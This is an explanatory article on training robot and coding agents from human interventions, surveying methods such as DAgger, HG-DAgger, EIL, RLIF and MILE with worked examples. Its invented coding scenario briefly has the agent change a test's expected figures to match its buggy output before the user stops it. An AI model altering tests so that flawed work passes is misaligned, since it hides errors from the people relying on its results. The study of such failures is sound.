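# Human interventions and takeovers during agent runs as a training signal

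## What an intervention is and what it records

A human intervention occurs when a person stops, redirects, corrects or replaces an automated agent during a task. A safety driver who takes the wheel of a self-driving car intervenes, and so does a programmer who halts a coding assistant that has begun editing the wrong file. Researchers and companies record these interventions and use them as training data, hoping the agent will need less help next time. What the agent can learn depends on what the record contains and how the training method uses it.

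### Policies, runs and credit

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent as a program that interacts with an environment by making decisions, called actions. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In the systems discussed here, the policy is usually a neural network that takes in the agent's observations, such as camera images or the text of a conversation and some files, and produces the next action. A run is one attempt at a task from start to finish, recorded as a sequence of observations and actions.

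Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded human actions. The trainer adjusts the network to give a high probability to what the human did in each recorded situation. Training maximises the average of log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy π assigns to action a in situation s. A well-known weakness of this method is that a small slip can carry the agent into a situation that no human demonstrator reached, where it has nothing to copy and is likely to slip again. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, give this compounding of errors as one reason to learn from interventions, which happen in situations the agent has reached.

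Reinforcement learning trains an agent with numerical rewards and needs no examples. The agent acts and receives a reward, and the training procedure changes its policy to increase the total reward it can expect. For software agents, the reward often comes only once, at the end of the run, from an automatic check such as a test suite.

That single number doesn't show the trainer which of the many decisions in a run caused the result. This is the credit assignment problem, which goes back to Marvin Minsky's work in 1961, and it gets worse as runs get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem in language models, puts current agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns and cites one bug-fixing setup in which agents averaged about 64. If the training method spreads the final reward evenly over a failed run, a wrong command at turn 3 receives the same penalty as each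 of the dozens of correct actions after it. *TRACE* (2026) points out that a final reward can rank a successful run above a failed one, but cannot separate the successful run's useful steps from its redundant or harmful ones. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes the same reward as growing sparser and noisier per step as the run lengthens.

One remedy is to go back to a given step, try a different action and compare the results. Zhang shows that this measures the effect of the action only if both attempts start from the same restored state, including the state of the outside environment, which is often hard to arrange. Reading the log instead may not reveal whether the action helped. Zhang constructs a case in which two hidden causal arrangements produce the same run text, action and reward, but the action helps in one and hurts in the other. An intervention adds outside judgement, entered partway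 through the run by a person who was watching it.

### Kinds of intervention

Interventions differ considerably in how much information they give the agent. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) separates evaluative feedback, on how well the agent is doing, from corrective feedback, on how it could do better. An emergency stop is almost purely evaluative. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) treats it as a yes-or-no signal that the behaviour should not continue, with no indication of what the agent should do instead.

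Refusing a permission is a narrower intervention. Many coding agents ask before they run a command, and the user can decline that one request while the work continues. According to GitHub's documentation, pressing Escape in the command-line version of Copilot denies the request and the agent continues without the denied tool, while Ctrl+C stops the agent entirely. Because each refusal applies to one proposed action, the log shows exactly what the user objected to, though it may not show why the agent proposed it.

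A person who corrects an agent in speech or text says what it should have done. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes OLAF, a system in which the user presses a stop button and then gives the robot a correction, for instance that it should move left to reach the tomato sauce. In the experiments, users typed their corrections. Programmers often wait until the agent has finished its turn before making such remarks. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 real coding sessions, therefore counts interruptions separately from "pushback", which it defines as a correction, a rejection or a report of failure in the user's next message. If the whole session counts as the run, both are interventions, but pushback comes after a stretch of finished work and could refer to any part of it.

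Users can edit or undo an agent's work without saying anything. The *SWE-chat* logs link each session, line by line, to the code the user finally saved, so a researcher can see which of the agent's lines the user rewrote and which the user deleted. An undo instead returns the work to an earlier state that the user presumably thought was sound. How precisely an undo locates a mistake depends on the software. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, creates a checkpoint at every user prompt, according to Anthropic's documentation. A user who rewinds after a long stretch of unsupervised work may therefore return to the start of it, well before anything went wrong.

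In a full takeover, the human performs the next actions in the agent's place. Spencer and colleagues give the example of a rally car that starts to skid. The expert takes control, brings the car back to the middle of the track and switches the learner on again. This kind of intervention gives a trainer the most information, provided that somebody records it. OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asks its user to take over for passwords and payment details, and *Introducing Operator* states that the system neither collects nor screenshots what the user enters in that mode. The log of such a takeover therefore omits the human's actions, for good privacy reasons. The takeover also doesn't indicate a mistake by the agent, because the product was designed to hand over at that point.

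One incident can combine several kinds of intervention. An OLAF user may stop the robot, explain the error, steer the arm by hand and then release it.

### The five parts of a log

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues collected 400 runs in which 20 people worked alongside a web agent (*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, 2026). For every step, they stored the action, whether the human or the agent took it, the time and a snapshot of the page. A trainer can extract five things from this kind of log: the agent's actions before the intervention, the moment of the intervention, the human's actions or words, the handback (when control returns to the agent), and the remaining steps, where the human could have intervened but did not.

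The rest of the discussion uses an invented example. A user asks a coding agent to add a monthly sales report to a shop's software, and the job takes 40 steps. For the first 11 steps, the agent reads files and plans sensibly. At step 12, it assumes that the database stores times in UTC, when the shop has always stored local time, and it then writes code based on that assumption. At step 18, a test prints a report that puts some late-evening sales in the wrong month. The agent carries on and starts changing the figures that the test expects. At step 21, the user stops it. In steps 22 to 24, the user corrects the time conversion, restores the test, adds a note about local time to the project's instructions, and hands control back to the agent. The agent finishes the job in steps 25 to 40, and the report is correct.

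| Part of the log | Where it is in the example | Training label it could yield |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions beforehand | Steps 1–21 | Keep the early steps; penalise, discard or rewrite those just before the stop |
| Moment of intervention | Step 21 | A penalty on that step |
| Human's actions or words | Steps 22–24 | Actions to copy, or instructions for rewriting the agent's earlier ones |
| Handback | Between steps 24 and 25 | A state from which the agent can safely continue |
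| Silence | Steps 1–20 and 25–40 | "Good enough": keep as acceptable behaviour |

The job succeeded, so a reward for the final result would credit all 40 steps, including the false assumption at step 12. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) met this problem in *Robot Learning on the Job*. A human operator rescued their robot arm whenever it got into difficulty, so every recorded run ended in success. The reinforcement-learning method they tried on these data struggled to learn which actions were valuable.

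Their own system, Sirius, labels each step as a demonstration, robot action or human intervention, then moves the 15 robot actions before each intervention into a separate pre-intervention class. Those 15 actions correspond to the operator's average reaction time of about two seconds. Sirius trains by imitation learning and weights each step by the share the trainer wants its class to have, divided by the class's share of the data. Human interventions get half of the total weight, and pre-intervention steps get none.

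Suppose the coding run above were the entire dataset and a trainer used these settings unchanged. The three human steps make up 7.5 percent of the run, so each would get a weight of 0.5 / 0.075, or about 6.7. Steps 7 to 21 would get a weight of 0, and the 22 remaining agent steps would each get about 0.9. Liu and colleagues also assigned rewards to the same classes for the reinforcement-learning method: 1 for completing the task, 0.25 for states under human control, −0.25 for those in the window and 0 elsewhere.

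Other methods use the same parts differently. OLAF has a language model pick the action that best fits the user's words, then substitutes it for the robot's actions in the window just before the stop. In the example, the user's note about local time could be used to replace the assumption at step 12, if the window reached back that far. Pronovost and colleagues use only the moment of the stop, assigning it a reward of −1 and every other step 0. Spencer and colleagues allow a human step to carry two labels. At the start of a rescue, the agent should learn to copy the human's action and to avoid the situation that made it necessary.

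Handback gets less attention than the rest, but it can also be informative. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) reports that people controlling a robot arm tend to step in when the robot cannot get into a difficult part of the task and to hand back control once they are through it. The two switches of control would then mark where that part begins and ends. In the coding example, the handback suggests that after step 24 the user considered the problem solved, or at least solved well enough to let the agent try again.

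Silence covers 36 of the 40 steps here, more of the log than anything else, but it is also the least certain evidence. Spencer and colleagues read it as approval, on the assumption that the expert takes over as soon as the robot leaves the region of acceptable behaviour. The user in the example stayed silent through steps 12 to 20, so a trainer who read silence as approval would label as good nine steps that either contained the mistake or followed from it. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021), a study of robot manipulation, notes that keeping the uncorrected parts of a run has helped in earlier work, but questions whether this holds in general, since the people training a robot may not be experts. A user may also be silent because they were not watching. Claude Code by default asks for approval of each action, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced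 users are more likely to switch this off, which leaves their logs without the explicit approvals found in a new user's log.

### Where the error began, and whether people agree

In this example the reader knows where the error began, but a trainer with only the log knows just that somebody pressed stop at step 21. The error began nine steps earlier, at step 12, and its first visible consequence came at step 18. A trainer who removes a fixed window of steps ending at the stop is guessing how far back the error began. A window of fifteen steps, as in Sirius, would remove the false assumption but also five sound steps, 7 to 11. A window of three would remove only steps 19 to 21 and leave the false assumption in the behaviour to be copied. One question for any method of this kind is therefore how closely the timing of an intervention, together with whatever the person did or said, locates the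 step where the error began.

People may also intervene too inconsistently for their interventions to work as labels. A colleague reading every line might have stopped the same agent at step 13. Another might have waited for the finished report before complaining, or rewritten the code without handing back control. Guo and colleagues found that some of their 20 participants regularly returned control after stepping in, while others tended to keep it. In the Sirius experiments, a single operator supervised each task, and the researchers warn that the results may reflect that person's skill and tolerance of risk.

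A stop also does not always mean that the agent was wrong. Anthropic had its model Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code. The most common, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, which suggests that something had gone wrong. But in 17 percent of cases the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, in 7 percent the user had enough help to continue alone, and in 5 percent the user had changed the requirements. A method that penalises every interrupted step would not distinguish between these cases.

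## Copying what the human did after taking over

The simplest way to train on a takeover is to treat the human's actions as extra demonstrations and have the policy learn to copy them, regardless of why the person stepped in. This method began as a fix for a weakness in plain imitation, and robotics groups still use it in training their most capable systems.

### How small errors grow

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, worked out how quickly the errors of plain imitation can compound as runs lengthen, once a slip has taken the policy into situations that nobody demonstrated. Take a run of T steps in which each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (bad). Suppose that, in the situations the expert meets, the policy chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε. Then:

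expected cost of the policy ≤ expected cost of the expert + T²ε

The square comes from multiplying two quantities that grow with the length of the run. The policy has T chances to make its first mistake, and after that mistake it may never recover, incurring a loss of up to 1 at each remaining step. The bound is tight, meaning that the extra loss does grow this way on some tasks, so doubling the length of a run can quadruple it.

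The picture changes if the policy has the same low error rate ε in the situations that it reaches by itself, mistakes included. The bound becomes:

expected cost of the policy ≤ expected cost of the expert + uTε

The term u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. A robot arm that makes 20 movements a second takes 600 steps in a 30-second task. With an ε of 0.001, the T² bound on the extra cost is 360, while the bound that uses u is 3 if u is 5.

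That comparison is a little generous, since an error rate of 0.001 is harder to achieve across all the unusual situations a poor policy gets into. The advantage also depends heavily on u. An expert can bring a drifting car back to its lane in a few steps, so u is small. If the robot has knocked the only workpiece off the table, no expert can save the run, so u is about as large as T and the advantage disappears.

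### Labels from an expert who is not in control

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the procedure that Ross and colleagues propose for reaching a low error rate in the policy's own situations. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the trainer fits a first policy to the recording.
2. That policy attempts the task and makes its own mistakes.
3. For every situation in those attempts, the expert gives the action that he or she would have taken.
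4. The trainer adds these pairs of situation and action to all the earlier data and fits a new policy to the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a number of rounds, and the trainer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The agent's own actions only determine which situations the expert has to supply answers for, and never become examples to copy. Early policies can reach situations that later ones will never see, so step 2 allows the system to carry out the expert's choice with probability β at each moment and the agent's otherwise, with β shrinking from round to round. Ross and colleagues report that the simplest version, in which the expert chooses all the actions in the first round and none afterwards, often does best.

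The guarantee is that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies will do worse than the expert by no more than uTε plus a constant. In this version, ε is the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected. The proof assumes unlimited runs in each round and a strongly convex loss function, a condition neural networks generally do not meet. With only a few runs per round, the number of rounds required grows with the square of uT. The proof's most important assumption is that the expert can give the right action in any situation.

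The expert can be a computer program, as when Ross and colleagues taught a policy to play Super Mario Bros. using labels from a near-optimal planner. Labelling is much harder for people. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* points out that a person would have to provide 600 labels for each attempt at the 30-second arm task, each an estimate of the movement the arm should have made.

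*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) describes a different problem, which arises when a person labels a driving agent's actions live by using the controls. People steer by watching how the car responds. If only the agent's actions reach the car, turning the wheel has no effect and the driver gets no feedback. If control switches at random between driver and agent, the car responds to the driver only some of the time, which feels like a delay in the steering. Drivers adapt to that, as pilots do when they sense that a control system is altering their inputs, and tend to overcorrect. The log then records how a person drives a car that responds only some of the time, and the policy learns to drive the same way.

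### HG-DAgger: the human decides when to take over

The remedy of Kelly and colleagues is to let the person drive properly or not at all. The agent drives until the human expert judges that it has entered an unsafe situation. The expert then takes over, keeps full control until the car is safe, and hands it back. They call the method human-gated DAgger and write the gate as a switch, g:

action carried out = g(x) · human(x) + (1 − g(x)) · agent(o)

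In a situation x, g(x) equals 1 if the expert considers x unsafe and 0 otherwise. The agent receives only an observation, o, which contains less information than a person in the car can see and feel. From each run, the trainer keeps the observation and the human's action at every step where g(x) equals 1, and discards the agent's steps. The trainer then adds these pairs to the original demonstrations and the data from earlier rounds, and trains a new policy on the combined set.

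The log also records a number called doubt at the moment of each takeover. The agent is an ensemble of neural networks that each propose a steering angle and a speed, and their proposals tend to differ where the training data are thin. To calculate doubt, Kelly and colleagues compute the variance of the proposals for steering and for speed, square the two variances, add them and take the square root. After training, they average the doubt from the last quarter of all takeovers, since those involved the policies most like the finished one. They use this average as a threshold and count any situation with higher doubt as risky.

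In simulation, the finished policy drove much more safely when it started in situations below the threshold. The car had about 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre, compared with 7.5 and 12.1 when it started above the threshold. The researchers had limited both groups to similar-looking situations, so the difference did not come from starting some cars in hopeless positions. The timing of the takeovers evidently indicated where the policy was weak, but Kelly and colleagues used it to assess the finished policy and not to train it.

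The task was to weave between parked cars on a two-lane, one-way road, with an obstacle about every 30 metres. Every method began with the same policy, trained on 10,000 labels from an expert, then received up to 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than either DAgger or plain imitation. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the agent had control more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the drivers' labels were getting worse.

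Kelly and colleagues repeated the experiment on a real car with simulated obstacles. The expert took control by turning the wheel and gave it back with a button, while a separate safety driver watched the road. Over the first 5,000 samples of test driving, the plain imitation policy had one collision and left the road six times, the DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and stayed on the road. Its steering was also 21 percent closer to the human pattern than DAgger's, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions. One collision in about a kilometre is weak evidence for a ranking, and Kelly and colleagues treat the road test as a reason for further trials. They add that the method does not suit tasks in which a person cannot recognise danger and react quickly.

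### Rebalancing, nudging and starting again

Later methods still let the human decide when to take over, but change the training data. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* argues against discarding the agent's steps, because a policy trained only on demonstrations and rescues may behave quite differently from the one people were supervising, and then fail in new places where nobody has rescued it yet. Its method, Intervention Weighted Regression, also copies the agent's steps, mainly to keep the new policy close to the old one. Agent steps can easily outnumber human ones, so every training batch is half agent steps and half human steps. In the 40-step coding run described earlier, with 37 agent steps and 3 human ones, each human step would count about 12 times as much as an agent step.

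The experiments used a simulated robot arm that either threaded a rod through a ring or put a pod into a coffee machine and closed the lid. Each operator started with 30 demonstrations, then supervised three rounds of runs for each intervention method. Those three rounds roughly doubled the amount of human data. For comparison, the operators also recorded complete demonstrations that added the same amount of new data.

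| Training data and method | Threading, success (%) | Coffee machine, success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations only | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| More complete demonstrations | 76.7 | 64.9 |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3 | 69.6 |
| All steps, no rebalancing | 74.7 | not tested |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 87.3 | 87.5 |

One operator did the threading task and three did the coffee task. The figures come from the best checkpoint of each training run, so they are all somewhat inflated. When both methods were trained on the data gathered for HG-DAgger, Intervention Weighted Regression still reached 87.3 percent on threading and 85.6 percent on coffee, so its advantage came from how it used the data, not from better takeovers. One large round of interventions did about as well as repeated rounds on threading and about 7 points worse on coffee, so repeating rounds mattered less than DAgger's theory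 might suggest.

A takeover can also make the robot jerk. If the robot is pressing on something when control switches, the person will not instantly reproduce the same force, and the log records the resulting jerk as an action to copy. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) avoids the switch by keeping the policy running while the person holds a handle on the arm and pushes it in the right direction. The controller lets the arm yield to the push, and the person can feel the movement the policy is commanding. The log stores the difference between the policy's command and the corrected movement, along with the contact forces. A small additional network, called a residual policy, learns to predict that difference and adds it to the commands of the original policy, which stays unchanged.

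Xu and colleagues started with policies trained on 150 demonstrations each, which succeeded in 40 percent of attempts at standing books up on a shelf and 20 percent of attempts at fitting a belt over two pulleys. Adding a residual network trained on 50 episodes of corrections raised those rates to 100 and 70 percent, over 20 trials per task. The same network trained on ordinary takeovers did 45 and 30 percentage points worse. Retraining the whole policy on the old and new data together barely helped, because the 50 new episodes had little influence beside the original 150, and fine-tuning it on the corrections alone made it worse than the original policy. However, the residual network also used a force sensor that the original policy lacked. Without force data, the best alternatives were 45 points lower on the books and 20 on the belt, so a good part of the improvement came from sensing force.

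Xu and colleagues also found that it helped to train more often on the moments just after a correction began. The success rate fell when they gave the same emphasis to the moments just before a correction, which they attribute to the robot already going wrong by then. They got the best results by collecting all the corrections while the robot ran the original policy, then training once. When they instead updated the residual network every few episodes, the person had to make larger and larger corrections, and the final policy always failed.

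In *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an operator who takes over must first return the robot to a position that was common in the original demonstrations, whereas operators normally continue the task from wherever the robot got stuck. After this recovery, the operator completes the current part of the task (the correction). A heat map on the operator's screen shows where the grippers usually were. The run ends once the intervention is over. The trainer keeps only the human steps from such a run, but every step of a run that the robot completed alone.

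The argument for going back is that it is easier to learn. Getting a hanger into a shirt collar takes one precise movement, whereas many positions above the shirt are good enough to try again from. A policy that can back out of trouble gets several attempts, and if each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks quickly as k grows. Ending the run early, by contrast, keeps the later stages from starting in situations that a human arranged and that the policy may never reach by itself.

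Hu and colleagues' method, RaC, reached 78.3 percent success at hanging a shirt with 5 hours of data, compared with 75 percent for an earlier system that used about 89 hours of demonstrations. The robots and set-ups differed, so the reduction in data is approximate, but RaC also beat HG-DAgger in the team's own laboratory with equal amounts of human data. Operators who intervened as they liked recorded 3 to 10 times as many correction frames as recovery frames, while those following the recovery rule recorded 1 to 2 times as many. In a simulated assembly task, ending the run after the intervention also gave better results than letting it continue.

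Hu and colleagues also report that success rose with the number of recoveries a policy made per run, and they compare this to language models doing better when they reason for longer. But they measured this across successive rounds of training, and the later policies had seen more data of every kind, so the result does not establish that extra recoveries alone produced the extra success.

### Fleets and larger models

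All of these experiments involved a few robots and a few operators. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a system that trains one shared policy on up to 96 two-armed robots. The first stage of training is ordinary imitation, and the second is HG-DAgger. The five tasks range from arranging flowers to packing a phone with its accessories. Operators watch the robots and take over when necessary. The system stores every successful run in full and marks the human steps, but the HG-DAgger stage trains only on stretches in which the human was in control for a whole second.

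It also drops the first such stretches after each takeover, to remove the hesitation and abrupt movements that occur while a person is getting hold of the controls. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, got their best results by emphasising the first moments of a correction. The equipment probably explains the difference. A person pushing a handle on a moving arm doesn't have to recover from a switch of control, so the first push already shows what they want. After a remote takeover, the first second may mostly show the person getting ready.

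The researchers added another filter after noticing that 5 to 10 percent of examples had unusually large errors. It ignores the examples in each batch that the policy predicts worst. They concede that a large error does not prove the human was wrong. It may equally come from something the policy has yet to learn, in which case the filter discards an example the policy could have learned from.

With these precautions, average success over the five tasks rose from 36.3 to 81.0 percent, in 120 trials per task on two robots that had supplied no training data. Six human operators who controlled the robots directly also succeeded in about 81 percent of their trials. Using more robots did not always help. On a stool-assembly task, the policy scored 63 percent before any interventions, 2 percent after training on interventions from a single robot, 80 percent with four or eight robots, and 63 percent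 again with 16. *Learning from Fleet Experience* suggests that one robot and one operator gave the policy too narrow an experience, and that in large fleets each robot may have received too little human attention.

The remaining improvement, to an average of 97.3 percent, came without further corrections. People only reset the scene and marked each run as a success or a failure. The system took the last few seconds of each failed run, looked for similar moments in successful runs, and copied the robots' own actions from those moments more often. This was the only stage that used all 96 robots, and it used them only for packing phones, where success rose from 79.2 to 98.3 percent.

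Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, combines human corrections and the robot's own practice in a single training method. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a large model that receives camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. A second network, the value function, learns from past runs to predict how many steps remain until the task is done, with a heavy penalty for failure. Comparing its predictions before and after a series of actions gives the advantage of those actions, which is high if they brought the robot closer to success than expected. During training, the model's input includes the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task. The model therefore learns from both good and bad actions, and in use it always receives the positive label.

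Amin and colleagues exempt human corrections from this test, labeling every one positive whatever the value function predicts, because they assume experts always correct well. Elsewhere in the paper they are less confident, writing that even experts "cannot guarantee a consistent quality of interventions". They add that taking over disrupts the run and does little to improve subtler qualities such as speed, so they rely on corrections for large mistakes and on the robot's own practice for the rest.

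The full method more than doubled the number of successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and cut failures roughly in half. It is hard to tell how much the corrections contributed, because in their main comparisons Amin and colleagues do not train the same task with and without them. For box assembly, each of two rounds used 600 runs without human help and 360 with interventions, and the output per hour doubled. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds without any corrections raised output by half. After another 1,200 runs without corrections, the robot folded a shirt with its collar facing up in 97 percent of trials.

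### The steps before the takeover

In the coding example, the agent wrongly assumed at step 12 that the shop stored its times in UTC. The user stopped it at step 21 and repaired the damage in steps 22 to 24. The robot methods, if adapted to this log, would treat these steps as follows.

| Method | Human steps 22–24 | Agent steps 12–21 |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Copy | Discard |
| HG-DAgger as used on the fleet | Copy, except the first moments | Discard |
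| Intervention Weighted Regression | Copy, with half of the total weight | Copy, with less weight per step |
| Compliant Residual DAgger | Learn the difference from the agent's plan | Label as needing no correction |
| RaC | Copy, then end the run | Discard |
| π∗0.6 | Label as positive | Label by predicted progress |

None of them counts the user's decision to stop the agent as evidence against steps 12 to 21. Two of them would even teach the agent that the false assumption is acceptable. The value function in π∗0.6 could learn to score it as a mistake, but only from the outcomes of runs, and a run that the user rescues ends well. It would then penalise the false assumption only for the extra steps needed to repair it.

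This omission often does little harm in driving or handling objects, where repairing an error and preventing it take nearly the same action. A car that is about to leave its lane looks much like the same car a second earlier, so a policy that learns to steer back from the edge will probably start steering back sooner. In the coding run, steps 22 to 24 show how to fix a time conversion and restore a test, but preventing the error would have taken a very different action, checking how the database stores its times before writing any code.

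A policy can therefore learn to repair its mistakes well but keep making them. In Hu and colleagues' simulated task, successful runs by the RaC policy typically took longer than those by policies trained on complete demonstrations, because the robot kept backing out and trying again. The extra time is reasonable for a robot hanging up a shirt. But a coding agent trained in the same way could learn to move late-evening sales into the right month and still start its next job by assuming UTC.

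## Learning from the decision to intervene

Several methods turn a person's decisions about whether to intervene into training labels, and one of them can work even when the person's actions are poor.

### Silence as approval

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) presents a training method that treats a supervisor's decision not to intervene as a sign that the robot's action was good enough, though not necessarily the action the supervisor would have chosen.

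Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), trains a function Q(s, a) that assigns a cost to each action a in situation s. The robot always picks the action with the lowest cost. Each kind of step in the log puts a constraint on Q:

- An agent step without an intervention must cost no more than a threshold, B.
- An agent step shortly before a takeover must cost more than B.
- A human action must cost less than every other action available in that situation.

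Training may not be able to satisfy all of these constraints at once, so it minimises the amount by which Q violates them:

loss for a silent step = max(0, Q(s, a) − B)

loss for a step before a takeover = max(0, B − Q(s, a))

loss for a human step = sum over other actions a′ of max(0, Q(s, human action) − Q(s, a′))

With B at 0, a silent step with a cost of 0.4 adds 0.4 to the loss, while one with a cost of −0.2 adds nothing. The cost of a silent step therefore only has to stay under the threshold, even if another action would cost less, so EIL can use the supervisor's approval without training the robot to imitate itself. The constant λ weights the human steps relative to the other two kinds, and Spencer and colleagues set it to 1.

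Without the first two losses, the method reduces to HG-DAgger, which copies only the human's actions. Spencer and colleagues prove that a policy trained this way can become nearly perfect at recovering and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need to recover. They also show that the first two losses work without the third, so a robot could learn to stay in the acceptable region from emergency stops alone. The proofs require the loss to be convex, which it is not for neural networks.

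With EIL, somebody still has to decide how many steps before a takeover were bad. Spencer and colleagues chose 15, the same number as Sirius, but for a different reason. Their car planned 15 steps ahead, about three metres, and its plans had usually been leading towards trouble for 15 steps before the takeover. In the 40-step coding run, this setting would penalise steps 7 to 21, the same steps that the Sirius window would discard.

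In simulation, EIL learned from fewer samples than HG-DAgger, DAgger or plain imitation. On a real one-tenth-scale car learning to take a sharp right turn, it needed more data than HG-DAgger to stop colliding, with 311 samples of human driving against 223 and twice as many samples in total. But its finished policy steered more smoothly, with a jerkiness of 0.0135, compared with 0.0217 for HG-DAgger and 0.0114 for the human. Rescues contain a lot of abrupt steering, and EIL balanced them with smooth driving from the steps where the human did not intervene. The experiment used one expert on one corner, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

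In the simulation, the researchers also varied how strict the supervisor was, and the car learned fastest when the supervisor was moderately strict. A very strict supervisor took over so early that the car never reached the situations it needed to learn about, and a very lenient one gave it almost no feedback.

### A penalty just before the takeover

In *RLIF* (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback), Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) drop the requirement that the human act well. They give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied this would learn to brake hard at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation. People often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well, so RLIF relies on when the human intervenes.

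If the human intervenes at step t, the agent's action at step t − 1 receives a reward of −1. Every other step receives 0, including the human's own. The best possible total is then zero, for a policy that nobody needs to interrupt. The log mixes actions by the human with actions by older versions of the agent, so the trainer needs an off-policy algorithm, meaning one that can learn from actions the current policy would not have chosen. Luo and colleagues use an existing one, RLPD, without modification. Like other algorithms of its type, it learns an action-value function, in which higher is better this time. Simplified, the update is:

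Q(s, a) ← reward + γ × (value of the best action in the next situation)

The discount γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less.

In the coding run, the user has control from step 22, so step 21 receives −1 and the other 39 steps, including the false assumption at step 12, receive 0. The update then carries the penalty backwards. Estimated from this run alone, the value is −1 at step 21, −0.99⁹ (about −0.91) at step 12, and about −0.90 at step 11, so the false assumption gets almost the same blame as the sound step before it.

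Other runs can separate them. Suppose that in a second run the agent reaches the same point, checks how the database stores its times, and finishes without being stopped. Checking then has a value of 0. Because the update uses the best next action, the value of step 11 also rises to 0, while the false assumption stays at −0.91. RLIF therefore needs no hand-set window, but it needs many runs that pass through similar situations and continue differently. A robot arm that practises one insertion all afternoon easily produces such runs, while a coding agent with a new job each time produces far fewer.

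The method also needs people to intervene more often when the agent's action is worse. In the formal version, a simulated human compares the two possible actions using a reference value function, Q_ref:

probability of intervening = β if Q_ref(s, human's action) > Q_ref(s, agent's action) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

Luo and colleagues set β close to 1, for example 0.95. The margin δ is how much worse the agent's action must be before the human is likely to react. Q_ref represents the human's judgement, which can be much better than their skill. DAgger's proven limit on how far the trained policy falls short of the optimum includes the human's full shortfall in skill, while RLIF's includes only the smaller of the human's shortfalls in skill and judgement. Someone who drives badly but recognises bad driving could therefore train a policy that drives better than they do.

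Luo and colleagues tested this on simulated robots. The table gives their results for a two-legged walker, where 100 is a reference expert's score.

| Score of the intervener's own policy | RLIF, interventions timed by Q_ref | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger | HG-DAgger, random interventions on 85% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 | 112.7 |
| About 70 | 99.7 | 75.6 | 44.8 | 69.7 |
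| About 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 | 19.7 |

With an intervener who scored only 20, RLIF still reached 103. When the same intervener stepped in at random, RLIF scored 19, so it was learning from the timing of the interventions. But this intervener had a novice's skill and an expert's judgement of when to step in, which came from Q_ref. When Luo and colleagues replaced Q_ref with one trained on data from a 10 percent expert, the score fell from 103 to 34. The HG-DAgger intervener in the fourth column had no access to Q_ref and stepped in when its action differed enough from the agent's, so some of RLIF's lead may come from better-timed help. With a strong intervener in control for 85 percent of the steps, HG-DAgger did at least as well as RLIF.

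The same team then had a person supervise a real robot arm with a 3D mouse, starting from five mediocre demonstrations per task. After six rounds, which took 20 minutes, the arm fitted a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in all 20 trials. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth in 19 of 20 trials. Real human timing was evidently good enough for these tasks. Each attempt lasted at most 50 steps, or five seconds, so the penalty never had to be passed back over many steps to the action responsible.

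### Estimating how likely the person was to step in

RLIF gives a reward of 0 whenever the supervisor doesn't intervene, whether they were pleased with the agent's behaviour or just reluctant to take over. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) tries to tell these cases apart by modelling the decision to intervene. In its example, a kitchen robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. The owner is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because the likely outcome is worse. The owner also considers the effort of stepping in.

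Their model of a supervisor who would take action a in situation s is:

probability of intervening = Φ(Q(s, a) − average Q of the actions expected from the robot − c)

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The constant c stands for effort. The formula uses the actions the supervisor expects from the robot because people watching a moving robot have to decide whether to intervene before they see what it does next. To get the overall chance of an intervention, Korkmaz and Bıyık average over the actions the supervisor might take.

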